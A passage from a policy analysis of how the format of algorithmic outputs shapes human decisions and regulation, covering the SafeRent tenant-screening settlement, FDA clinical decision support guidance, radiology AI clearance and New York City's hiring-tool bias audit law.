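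Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with simulated AI advice. HR Dive reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its preferences, and with a severely biased one, their choices were only slightly less biased than the advice. The effect looks milder in court work, where *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people checking debt cases had a small general tendency to over-rely on incorrect AI recommendations.

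Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the researchers had made it discriminatory. In its summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This experiment and the one by Wilson and colleagues tested only recommendations, so neither shows whether a score would have had less influence.

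People also rely on a system in some cases and not in others, which researchers call selective reliance and which can be useful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-maltreatment hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some scores were wrong because the tool had miscalculated information about families' histories. Staff were less likely to follow these scores, even when overriding the tool required a supervisor's approval. They could look up the correct history in their own records, which a landlord reading a stranger's file generally can't do.

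When people choose which recommendations to follow, their prejudices can also affect the result. In Kentucky, judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk, according to Albright. An audit of the recommendations alone would not detect this difference.

### Whether the differences match the rules

The best evidence indicates that a recommendation influences people more than a flag or a risk level that implies the same action. Kentucky's 30–40% is the most credible estimate of this effect, because it comes from real cases and much of the paper is about ruling out other causes. Adam and colleagues found a larger difference, but in written scenarios where the participants' choices had no consequences. A law that put heavier duties on recommendations than on descriptive labels would therefore reflect a real difference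 in behaviour. New York City's and Colorado's laws don't do this, as both list recommendations and classifications side by side.

Colorado distinguishes scores, flags and recommendations from plain summaries, but there is much less evidence on whether people act differently on them than on a summary. Among these studies, only the one with 35 trauma providers tested this directly, and it found no significant difference. In the sepsis experiment, a list of options changed about as many decisions as a single recommendation, so a less directive format does not necessarily have less influence. The physicians who got the most directive advice also made the best decisions, which shows that greater influence does not necessarily mean greater harm.

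If descriptive wording does weaken a system's influence, a vendor that rewords "decline" as "elevated risk" to escape a law also achieves, perhaps unintentionally, some of the law's purpose. I would not rely on this much in hiring. Participants in these experiments judged only a handful of cases, whereas a recruiter may have to pick 200 people out of 1,000. That recruiter needs some way to choose, and after a few weeks of using the same label will probably have learned what it implies. The experiments also didn't test sorted lists, and a recruiter short of time may follow a list's order without trusting the software.

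### A remedy based on format: the SafeRent settlement

Lawyers for renters in Massachusetts have tried to change landlords' decisions by changing what tenant-screening software shows them. In May 2022 two renters, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent, which sells screening reports to landlords. They sued on behalf of people who pay with housing vouchers, public money that covers most or all of the rent. They alleged that SafeRent's score relied heavily on debts unrelated to renting and led landlords to reject voucher holders, especially Black and Hispanic ones, at disproportionate rates (Cohen Milstein, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion to Certify the Classes*, 2024). SafeRent denied wrongdoing. It left the final decision to landlords, but the plaintiffs and the US Department of Justice argued that it could still be accountable because its algorithm played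 a role in access to housing (Fortune, 2024). In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead. The parties then settled, and the court gave the settlement final approval in November 2024 (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Final Approval Order*, 2024).

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) defines a SafeRent Score as a three-digit number together with a result of "approved," "approved with conditions," or "declined," based on criteria the landlord sets. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score, or an accept or decline recommendation based on a tenant-screening score, in reports from its "affordable" model, which many landlords use for voucher holders. Landlords still receive the underlying information. To get a score from either of SafeRent's other two models, a landlord must certify that the applicant has no voucher.

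Under the agreement, SafeRent can bring back a score during the five years if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization that both sides accept, finds it valid for voucher holders. A press release from Greater Boston Legal Services (2024), which represented the renters, instead describes this check as applying to scores that SafeRent wants to use after the five years.

The agreement removes both the score and the recommendation, so the company cannot simply drop one and keep the other. Its definition of a tenant-screening score also covers any "rating" of an applicant's likely behaviour as a tenant, so letter grades would not get around it. But SafeRent may still pass on a credit score from another company, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the source. A landlord can apply a cut-off to that score, and credit scores draw on the kind of debt that the plaintiffs objected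 to. The ban on recommendations also covers only those based on a tenant-screening score, so a fixed rule such as "decline anyone with an unpaid collection account" might fall outside it.

Greater Boston Legal Services expected landlords to evaluate voucher holders more thoroughly, using their full record. The Kentucky results give some reason to think decisions will change, since a landlord can no longer point to a "declined" on the report. But a landlord who looks mainly at the credit score may still reject many of the same people. The clauses that set out these changes do not require SafeRent or its customers to count how many voucher holders landlords accept.

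## Medical decision software and the line between options and a single answer

In the United States, a program that advises doctors can count as a medical device, and its maker often needs the FDA's permission to sell it. Congress exempted some of these programs in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Whether a program qualifies depends partly on the form of its advice. The FDA at first distinguished strictly between offering options and giving a single answer, but in January 2026 it decided not to enforce part of that distinction.

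### The four criteria

The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, the agency explains how it reads the four criteria, all of which a program has to meet:

1. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
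2. It must display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results, guidelines or published studies.
3. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It must let that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

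Suppose a program reads a kidney failure patient's diagnosis, test results and age from the medical record and lists the treatments that practice guidelines support. It uses ordinary medical information and no images or signals. A list of treatments for a doctor counts as a recommendation. To meet the last criterion, the program should list its inputs and guidelines, describe in plain language how its makers developed and tested it, show how the patient fits the conditions for each treatment, and report any missing data. If it does all this, it isn't a device, and its maker doesn't have to submit anything to the FDA.

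The form of the output matters mainly under the third criterion, the recommendation criterion. The fourth, the review criterion, limits what a developer can gain by changing the form. For example, the FDA describes a program that ranks depression treatments by comparing the patient with a database of clinical studies. It offers several options, but it is still a device if the doctor can't get the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

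Congress also let the health secretary bring exempt software back under regulation. After notice and a comment period, the secretary can issue an order removing the exemption for a particular function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### The 2022 guidance

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a consultancy's transcript of it, despite the title. The FDA read the recommendation criterion as covering software that gives clinicians information and options, but not software that gives a specific "output or directive". A list of treatments met the criterion, ranked or not, but a single treatment, a treatment plan for a particular patient or an urgent alarm did not.

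The FDA also treated a risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, along with a message that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. Under this reading, software that produced either could not qualify for the exemption.

The agency's reason was automation bias. It argued that a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information than one who sees several. It cited a 2004 conference paper about time-critical decision systems to support this. The sepsis experiment described in the previous section gives the argument only limited support, since a list of options changed about as many decisions as a single recommendation did.

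If a program could not display only "drug A", it could display the ranked list "A, B, C", and a clinician who always took the first option would make the same decisions. The FDA set no minimum number of options. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), the transcript of an October webinar, an official said there might be a couple of options, a few or a lengthy list. The official also thought that "do nothing", on its own, would be a single output. A developer who believed that only drug A made sense therefore had a reason to add B and C, which would make the advice worse.

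One of the agency's own examples shows that a list of several products may give the clinician only one judgement about the patient. Both versions of the guidance treat a program as exempt if it works out which class of allergy drug is likely to help a patient most and then lists the medicines in that class, provided the program meets the review criterion.

In the webinar, one FDA official said that some developers might adjust their software and choose the non-device path. Much of this redesign would be useful, because developers have to explain more to meet the review criterion, but adding weak options to a list has no such benefit.

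Lawyers for the industry objected that the FDA had gone beyond the statute. Cooley's *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) said that the new reading included conditions that Congress had not written. The objection has some force, because the statute refers to "recommendations", and in ordinary English a single piece of advice is a recommendation. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the conditions were unnecessary and were holding back new software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

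### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on January 6, 2026, and a corrected version on January 29. The agency removed the sentence about risk scores and the passage arguing that a single answer makes automation bias more likely, but kept the rule that a specific output or directive fails the recommendation criterion. It also added that it intends to exercise enforcement discretion where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not plan to enforce device requirements against it.

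The table applies both versions to five outputs, assuming that the program uses only ordinary medical information and explains itself adequately.

| What the clinician sees | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A ranked list of treatments | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommended antibiotic | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Device | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce |
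| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |
| An alarm for sepsis | Device | Device |

Removing the sentence about risk scores did not make the scores exempt. The FDA includes the scores it now treats leniently in its list of single outputs, so that leniency is at the agency's discretion.

The agency also changed how it treats urgency. In 2022, software that supported a time-critical decision failed the recommendation criterion. In 2026, urgency counts only against the review criterion, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice. The new enforcement discretion covers only software that meets every other criterion, so software that gives a single answer for an urgent decision can't receive it.

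The FDA's 2022 guidance listed, as an example of a device, a program that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. The 2026 guidance drops that example and adds a very similar one to the exempt list, in which the program tells the doctor that the patient belongs to the group for which the FDA has approved a particular chemotherapy drug. If only one drug fits, the two messages give the doctor almost the same information. The new wording ties the output to the drug's official labelling, which limits what the program can suggest, but a developer could still turn much of the older product into the newer one by rewriting a sentence.

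### Cardiovascular risk over years and over a day

Under its 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some risk scores. One example is a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a heart hormone. The same program stays under full oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation.

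Even in 2022, the agency did not always enforce its rules against long-term risk scores. At the webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke Health asked about a standard score for long-term cardiovascular risk. An official replied that the agency already used enforcement discretion, under separate guidance, for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as a risk score from clinical guidelines. The 2022 rule on scores therefore mattered most for new or complex models, including those that predicted the same thing as an established calculator.

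Mark Sendak, also of Duke, pointed out that a developer could meet the time limit by lengthening an algorithm's prediction window until clinicians had time to read the relevant literature, and asked how long would be enough. The official declined to name a cut-off, saying it depended on the condition and the setting. The 2026 guidance doesn't name one either. It treats predictions of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant leniently but keeps 24-hour predictions of cardiovascular events under oversight, which leaves much of the range in between unclear.

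A longer window can sometimes preserve the ranking of patients exactly. Suppose each patient has a fixed daily chance *q* of an event. The chance of an event within *n* days is then

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A patient with a daily risk of 0.5% has a 30-day risk of about 14%, and one with a daily risk of 0.1% has a 30-day risk of about 3%. A hospital that wants to act on everyone above 0.3% a day can set its threshold at 8.6% over 30 days and select the same patients, so the 30-day score is functionally equivalent to the 24-hour score.

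The calculation fails when risk changes quickly, as it does in most emergencies. A smoker with a 20% risk over ten years has an average risk of about 1 in 16,000 per day. Someone who arrives at hospital with severe chest pain may have a similar ten-year risk but be in far greater danger that day. A long-term score can't reliably tell these patients apart, so a developer can't replace an emergency warning with a ten-year estimate. The time limit is therefore harder to get around than the rule on options, at least when the two windows are far apart. It also reflects whether the clinician has time to check the advice, which affects the decision.

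### Arguments over the new leniency

The best argument for the 2026 change is that some patients have only one reasonable treatment or diagnosis. The FDA now gives the example of a program that lists possible diagnoses but may show just one when the others are highly improbable. Under the 2022 guidance, its developer would have had to add improbable diagnoses to stay outside device regulation. The sepsis experiment also gave no sign that a single recommendation led physicians to make worse choices.

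The change also gives similar treatment to outputs that serve the same purpose. If a clinician can read a single answer off the top of a ranked list, regulating single answers while exempting ranked lists burdens developers without much benefit to patients. The agency now relies more on the review criterion, which concerns what the clinician can check.

The main difficulty is deciding when only one option is appropriate. The developer decides this before the product goes on sale, and without a submission the FDA has no routine chance to check the decision. A developer whose model wrongly rules out a second treatment may sincerely believe that the condition applies. The FDA's own examples don't make the condition any stricter. One is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, though doctors can often choose among several.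 The condition fits the cardiovascular score even less well, because a probability isn't a treatment option.

Developers can't count on the leniency either. The guidance gives them no legal rights, and the FDA still considers the software a device. The agency has also dropped proposed leniency before. Its 2019 draft proposed enforcement discretion for some low-risk software, including programs whose basis a clinician couldn't evaluate independently. The final guidance left that out, although discretion under other guidance documents remained (Arnold & Porter, 2022). A company that removed the extra options from its product in 2026 might have to put them back, or apply for clearance, under a later version of the guidance.

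The 2026 change has weakened the incentive to add artificial options but has not removed it. A developer who wants more certainty still has a reason to show a list, because a list meets the recommendation criterion itself. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, which seems right.

### Radiology, where the form decides the class

Software that analyses scans can't use the exemption, because it fails the first criterion whatever it displays. The form of its output still matters, since the FDA uses it to decide what type of device the software is. Triage software alerts a radiologist to a scan that may need urgent attention. Detection software marks suspicious places on an image, and diagnostic software characterizes a finding, for instance by scoring a lesion that the radiologist has selected. A fourth type combines detection and diagnosis.

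One model could supply all of these products from the same hidden scores. For example, if it estimates the probability of cancer in each region of a mammogram, the vendor could use the highest probability to flag the whole scan, outline every region above a threshold, or show a percentage when the radiologist clicks on a lesion.

The FDA says it can't treat detection and diagnostic software interchangeably because they need different tests. An examiner judging the outlines drawn by detection software has to know how many cancers it finds and how often it marks healthy tissue. An examiner judging the percentage given by diagnostic software has to know whether malignant lesions score higher than benign ones once a radiologist has picked them out. In this case, the form of the output is a reasonable guide to what needs testing.

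A vendor also gains less by changing the form of its output than it would under the exemption. Makers in all four classes normally have to submit a 510(k), a premarket notification that compares a new device with one already legally on the market. Moving from a diagnostic score to a triage flag changes the evidence they need, but the FDA still reviews the product. Radiologists may treat a triage flag as a diagnosis, a use that a test of triage might not cover.

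In October 2025, a petition on behalf of the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let manufacturers that already had a clearance sell further products of the same type without a new 510(k), subject to conditions such as monitoring after sale. Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would also cover entirely new products with new designs and data.

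Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA denied the request on April 1, 2026. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes the agency's reasons in more detail. One was its experience with one type of detection or diagnostic software. Over several years, the FDA had put on hold every 510(k) for that type that it eventually cleared, partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these manufacturers already had a clearance for similar software. The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when a product got worse. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The clearance requirement therefore remains, and the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025.

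A developer can still build exempt software on top of a cleared product. The FDA counts a radiologist's report as medical information, along with a summary of what legally marketed detection software found, such as the number of marks on a scan. A second program could use that summary and the patient's history to suggest follow-up options without analysing the image. This resembles the layering described earlier under the EU's AI Act, where a firm puts ordinary software around a model. But the FDA's rule requires the image-reading software to be legally marketed, so adding the second program doesn't exempt the first from review.

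### Language models and output without a fixed form

A regulator can inspect the screens of a conventional program, but a language model may list five treatments in reply to one question and name a single drug in reply to the next. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter used simulated clinical scenarios to test whether two popular models would stay within the exemption. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), reports that both models readily gave device-like advice across a range of scenarios, even when instructed to comply with the FDA's guidance. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that they did so most often in simulated emergencies.

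The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The experiment also predates the 2026 guidance, under which the FDA might no longer enforce device rules against some of the single answers. The guidance would make less difference in emergencies, where the models broke the rules most often, because the FDA still treats urgent advice as failing the review criterion, however many options it contains.

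The form of a model's answers can also change between versions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) checked answers to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images for disclaimers, such as a statement that the output is no substitute for medical advice. Among language models, the share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. A disclaimer wouldn't make a program exempt, but the decline shows that the wording around an answer can change greatly in three years.

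As of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The previous month, the FDA had published a discussion paper on how it might regulate such devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a proposed scale for how independently a function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct the clinician, to giving information that directs an action, to acting by itself. On such a scale, software that gave a single answer instead of a list of options would presumably face more scrutiny, whereas under the 2016 exemption that difference can decide whether the FDA reviews the software at all. The discussion paper doesn't change policy, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that draft guidance on generative AI is one of the agency's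 top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

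## Hiring tools under New York City's bias audit law

Under New York City's hiring law, the employer that would have to comply first decides whether the law applies, as the company does under the FDA's exemption. The employer has to consider what its software produces and how much weight its recruiters give that output. The law's list of outputs is broad, so a vendor gains little by turning a score into a flag. Most of the evidence that employers avoid the law concerns how much weight recruiters give the output.

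### What the law covers

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) collects the law, the department's rule, earlier drafts of the rule and answers to common questions. An independent auditor must carry out a yearly bias audit, which looks for differences between sexes, races and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer may keep using a tool that does badly in its audit, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

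The law covers a tool that uses machine learning or a similar technique, issues a "simplified output", and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring. The City of New York's 2023 rule defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification, such as a score or a tag. The rule excludes software that only translates or transcribes text, such as by converting a résumé from a PDF. Even the warm and neutral summaries in the earlier hiring example might count, because their tone sorts applicants into two groups, which is arguably a classification.

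The rule then says when an employer relies on the output enough for the law to apply. Any one of these is sufficient:

1. The employer relies solely on the output, "with no other factors considered".
2. The output is one of several criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other.
3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

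The third part of the rule's first draft, from September 2022, also covered outputs that an employer used to "modify" a conclusion. This would include a recruiter moving an applicant from "no" to "maybe" after seeing a high score. The department dropped the word "modify" in December 2022. The final version also widened the technical definition to include more kinds of software. The earlier definition had covered only models that developers refined with methods such as cross-validation.

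The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. According to the department's answers, an employer needs no audit to scan a bank of résumés or invite people to apply. An employer could score 10,000 old résumés and invite the top 200 to apply without anyone having to test whether the score favoured one group.

### Nominal and effective weight

The second part of the reliance test compares the weights of criteria. But the weight an employer gives a criterion in a formula (the nominal weight) can differ greatly from how much of the difference between candidates comes from that criterion (the effective weight).

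Suppose an employer rates job finalists on a software score, which counts for 40%, an interview, which counts for 40%, and experience, which counts for 20%. The rule doesn't require this employer to get an audit, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, the employer considers other factors, and nobody uses the score to overrule a decision.

The marks vary by different amounts, however. The software spreads the finalists widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far marks typically lie from the average) of 20 points. The interviewers give most people between 65 and 75, so the standard deviation is only 5. For experience it is 10. If the three marks are independent, the variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

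(0.4 × 20)² + (0.4 × 5)² + (0.2 × 10)² = 64 + 4 + 4 = 72.

The score supplies 64 of the 72, so its effective weight is about 89%. If the marks also follow a normal distribution, an employer that hired the top 20 by score alone would pick about 16 of the same 20 people. An employer that hired by interview alone would pick about six of them.

An employer can also change its weights to avoid the law. Suppose the same company had started with weights of 50% for the score, 30% for the interview and 20% for experience. The law would have applied, and the score's effective weight would have been about 94%. If the company then changed the weights to 40%, 40% and 20%, it would no longer need an audit and would still hire about 19 of the same 20 people.

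The result also depends on how the employer divides up its criteria. If the score counts for 40% and the interview has four sections worth 15% each, the score outweighs every other criterion, even though the interview makes up 60% of the total. An employer could instead ask the vendor to split the score into "skills match" and "experience match" at 20% each. The rule doesn't specify whether these would count as one criterion or two.

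Effective weight would be a better measure but harder to apply. Marks are often correlated, for instance when an interviewer has already seen the score, and the variance then can't be divided neatly between the criteria. Many recruiters use no formula. An employer can also calculate effective weight only after a batch of real decisions, whereas the law requires the audit before the first use. The simplest partial fix is to divide each mark by its standard deviation before weighting it. With weights of 40, 40 and 20, the score and the interview would then each have an effective weight of about 44%.

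The first part of the test, on sole reliance, may cover some employers that the second part does not. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black reported lawyer K.C. Halm's view that an employer has arguably relied solely on a tool if the tool discards most applications and leaves 30 for people to read. The department's answers support this reading because they treat screening at any stage as an employment decision. The company in the example would therefore need an audit if software alone had chosen its 100 finalists from 1,000 applicants. To avoid the audit, it could have a recruiter glance at each résumé, give it a mark out of 100, and weight that mark equally with the software's score.

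### Two formulas for the same scores

When the law applies, the form of a tool's output determines how the auditor measures bias. If the tool selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates each demographic group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool selects or places in a given category. If the tool scores people, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group. New York's law sets no minimum ratio, but US enforcement agencies generally treat a selection ratio below 0.8 as evidence of harm to a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

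Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and the employer wants to interview the 40 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
| Score in the top 40 | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |

If the tool shows a score, the employer publishes a ratio of 0.82. If it flags the top 40 applicants instead, the employer publishes 0.43, although it interviews the same people either way. The ratios differ because the first compares how often each group scores above the median, while the employer is choosing the top fifth, where differences between groups are often larger. The example is fairly severe. If the two groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread and different averages, the second ratio would be about 0.70, which is still below 0.8. A ratio of 0.43 requires a further difference, such as a wider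 spread in group A's scores.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median cutoff unrealistic because employers set their own thresholds. They recommend measuring disparities at every point on the score scale, which would give the same results whether the vendor shows the score or shows only a flag based on it.

The median was still an improvement on the department's September 2022 draft, which used the ratio of groups' average scores. A vendor could have raised that ratio without changing anyone's rank by adding the same number of points to every score. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.80. Adding 50 points to every score gives averages of 90 and 100 and a ratio of 0.90. The extra points don't change how many people score above the median, because the median rises by the same amount.

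In September 2023, Fleischer-Black compared five of the first audits that employers published. Bloomberg, The Hartford and Frito-Lay sorted candidates into two groups and reported selection rates, while Morgan Stanley and NBCUniversal scored candidates and reported scoring rates. The auditors of both scoring tools followed the law but wrote that, in their professional view, it did not prescribe the right measurement. Morgan Stanley's lowest ratio was 0.903, across 263,064 applications. The Hartford reported ratios as low as 0.33, but from only 276 applications for two jobs, so chance could explain much of the gap. None of the five audits shows that an employer chose a format to get a better ratio.

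At least one vendor has offered the same hidden score in several formats. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications that passed through pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. Its models gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Some clients saw three bands instead, sometimes colored red, yellow and green, and others could have five.

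An auditor can also change the result by choosing which applications to combine. Across all positions in the same data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions had a ratio for Black applicants that was below 0.8 and statistically significant. Those positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. New York's rule lets an auditor pool data from many employers, and the department's worked example does so. A tool could recommend only men for doctor jobs and only women for nursing jobs and still look balanced in a pooled audit.

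### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

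These figures don't measure how often employers break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them and don't have to publish that decision or their reasons. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or had no duty under it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The study's sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

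Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and job. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Of 25 reports from 2023, they could match only 13 to a report from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year. The other employers may have broken the law or stopped using the tool.

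The two studies seem to disagree about how well the tools do, which may be partly because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. A full audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two), so many audits can contain a low ratio even if few ratios are low. The second sample is also larger and later.

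Missing data make both figures less certain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selected 40 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the race of 20 more applicants is unknown. If all 20 belong to the group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 33% (40/120) to 50% (60/120). If the highest group's rate is 45%, the true ratio could be as low as 0.74 instead of the published 0.89. By this method, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8, but that is close to a worst case, since the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28%.

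### Why an employer might publish nothing

The employers that published no audit fall into several groups, and only some of them were practising avoidance.

| What the employer did | Position under the law | Evidence that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Used no covered tool | No duty | Likely, but nobody knows how many |
| Stopped using a tool for New York jobs | No duty | One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had not used its tools there, in order to comply |
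| Kept the tool and counted another factor at least equally | No duty if true; avoidance if the aim was to escape the audit | Auditors and lawyers described it to Fleischer-Black |
| Used a covered tool without knowing about the law | Breach | No direct evidence |
| Paid for an audit and withheld it | Breach if the employer used the tool | Auditors described it in a companion study to that of Wright and colleagues |
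| Posted an audit where investigators missed it | Depends on how hard it was to find | Two more audits turned up when Wright and colleagues asked employers |

The best evidence of avoidance is Fleischer-Black's reporting. Paul White, an auditor, said that several of his clients set their audits aside after the final rule came out in April 2023, because they believed that their recruiters were involved enough. A lawyer, James Sherer, had heard from organizations that took a similar position. White's clients attributed their decision to a change in the definition, but the test of whether an output outweighs other criteria had been in the draft since September 2022. They may have waited for the final text before relying on the test.

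These accounts don't show whether any employer changed how it hired. An employer that relies less on a score has reduced the risk the law was meant to address. One that only adjusts the nominal weights, as in the example of the 20 jobs, has avoided the law. One that writes "40%" in a policy while its recruiters hire in order of score has broken the law. In each case, a job seeker would find no audit on the employer's website. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and any of these explanations would fit.

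An employer also has a reason to break the law outright. Wright and colleagues calculate that a violation could cost at most $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal agency bring a much larger discrimination case. They know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

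### Enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* says these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that performs many of these bias audits.

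All 32 companies had already published audits, since the department took their names from research at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows that the department reviewed published audits poorly. It provides no evidence about the much larger number of employers that published nothing, including any that adjusted their weights to stay outside the law.

The department mostly waits for complaints, and the Comptroller's staff found that complaints often don't reach it. When the staff called the city's 311 line to report a problem with a hiring tool, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer. Even if 311 handled these calls better, applicants would still have trouble complaining, because an employer that has decided the law doesn't apply gives them no notice that software was involved.

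Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council in June 2025 that her department had received few complaints, had no special expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for the bias audit law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

According to Timko and Schmidt, the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It plans to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could show how recruiters use a score, not just what the employer's policy says. But it declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. An employer that wrongly decides it is exempt leaves no public trace, so the department would probably see little evidence even if violations were common.

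### Proposals to close the gap

Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024) describes two state bills pending in March 2024, Senate bill S7623 and Assembly bill A9315. Both would require an audit whenever a tool helps people make an employment decision, even if those people give more weight to something else. An employer would need an audit whether it gave a tool's score 40% of the weight or 5%. The bills would also let applicants sue both the employer and the vendor, so enforcement would no longer depend on a city department, though applicants would still have to learn that a tool was used.

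Wright and colleagues instead propose covering any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would remove the reliance test and with it the main way to avoid the current law. But coverage would then depend almost entirely on the form of the output, so vendors would have more reason to replace scores with summaries than they do now.

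The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. Illinois has gone further by amending its human rights law. The amendments, in effect since January 1, 2026, require notice when employers use AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). An employer presumably can't escape that prohibition by giving the interview the same weight as the score on paper, but a rejected applicant would still have to find out that the score had caused the harm.

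## How courts treat transactions arranged to fit a tax or customs rule

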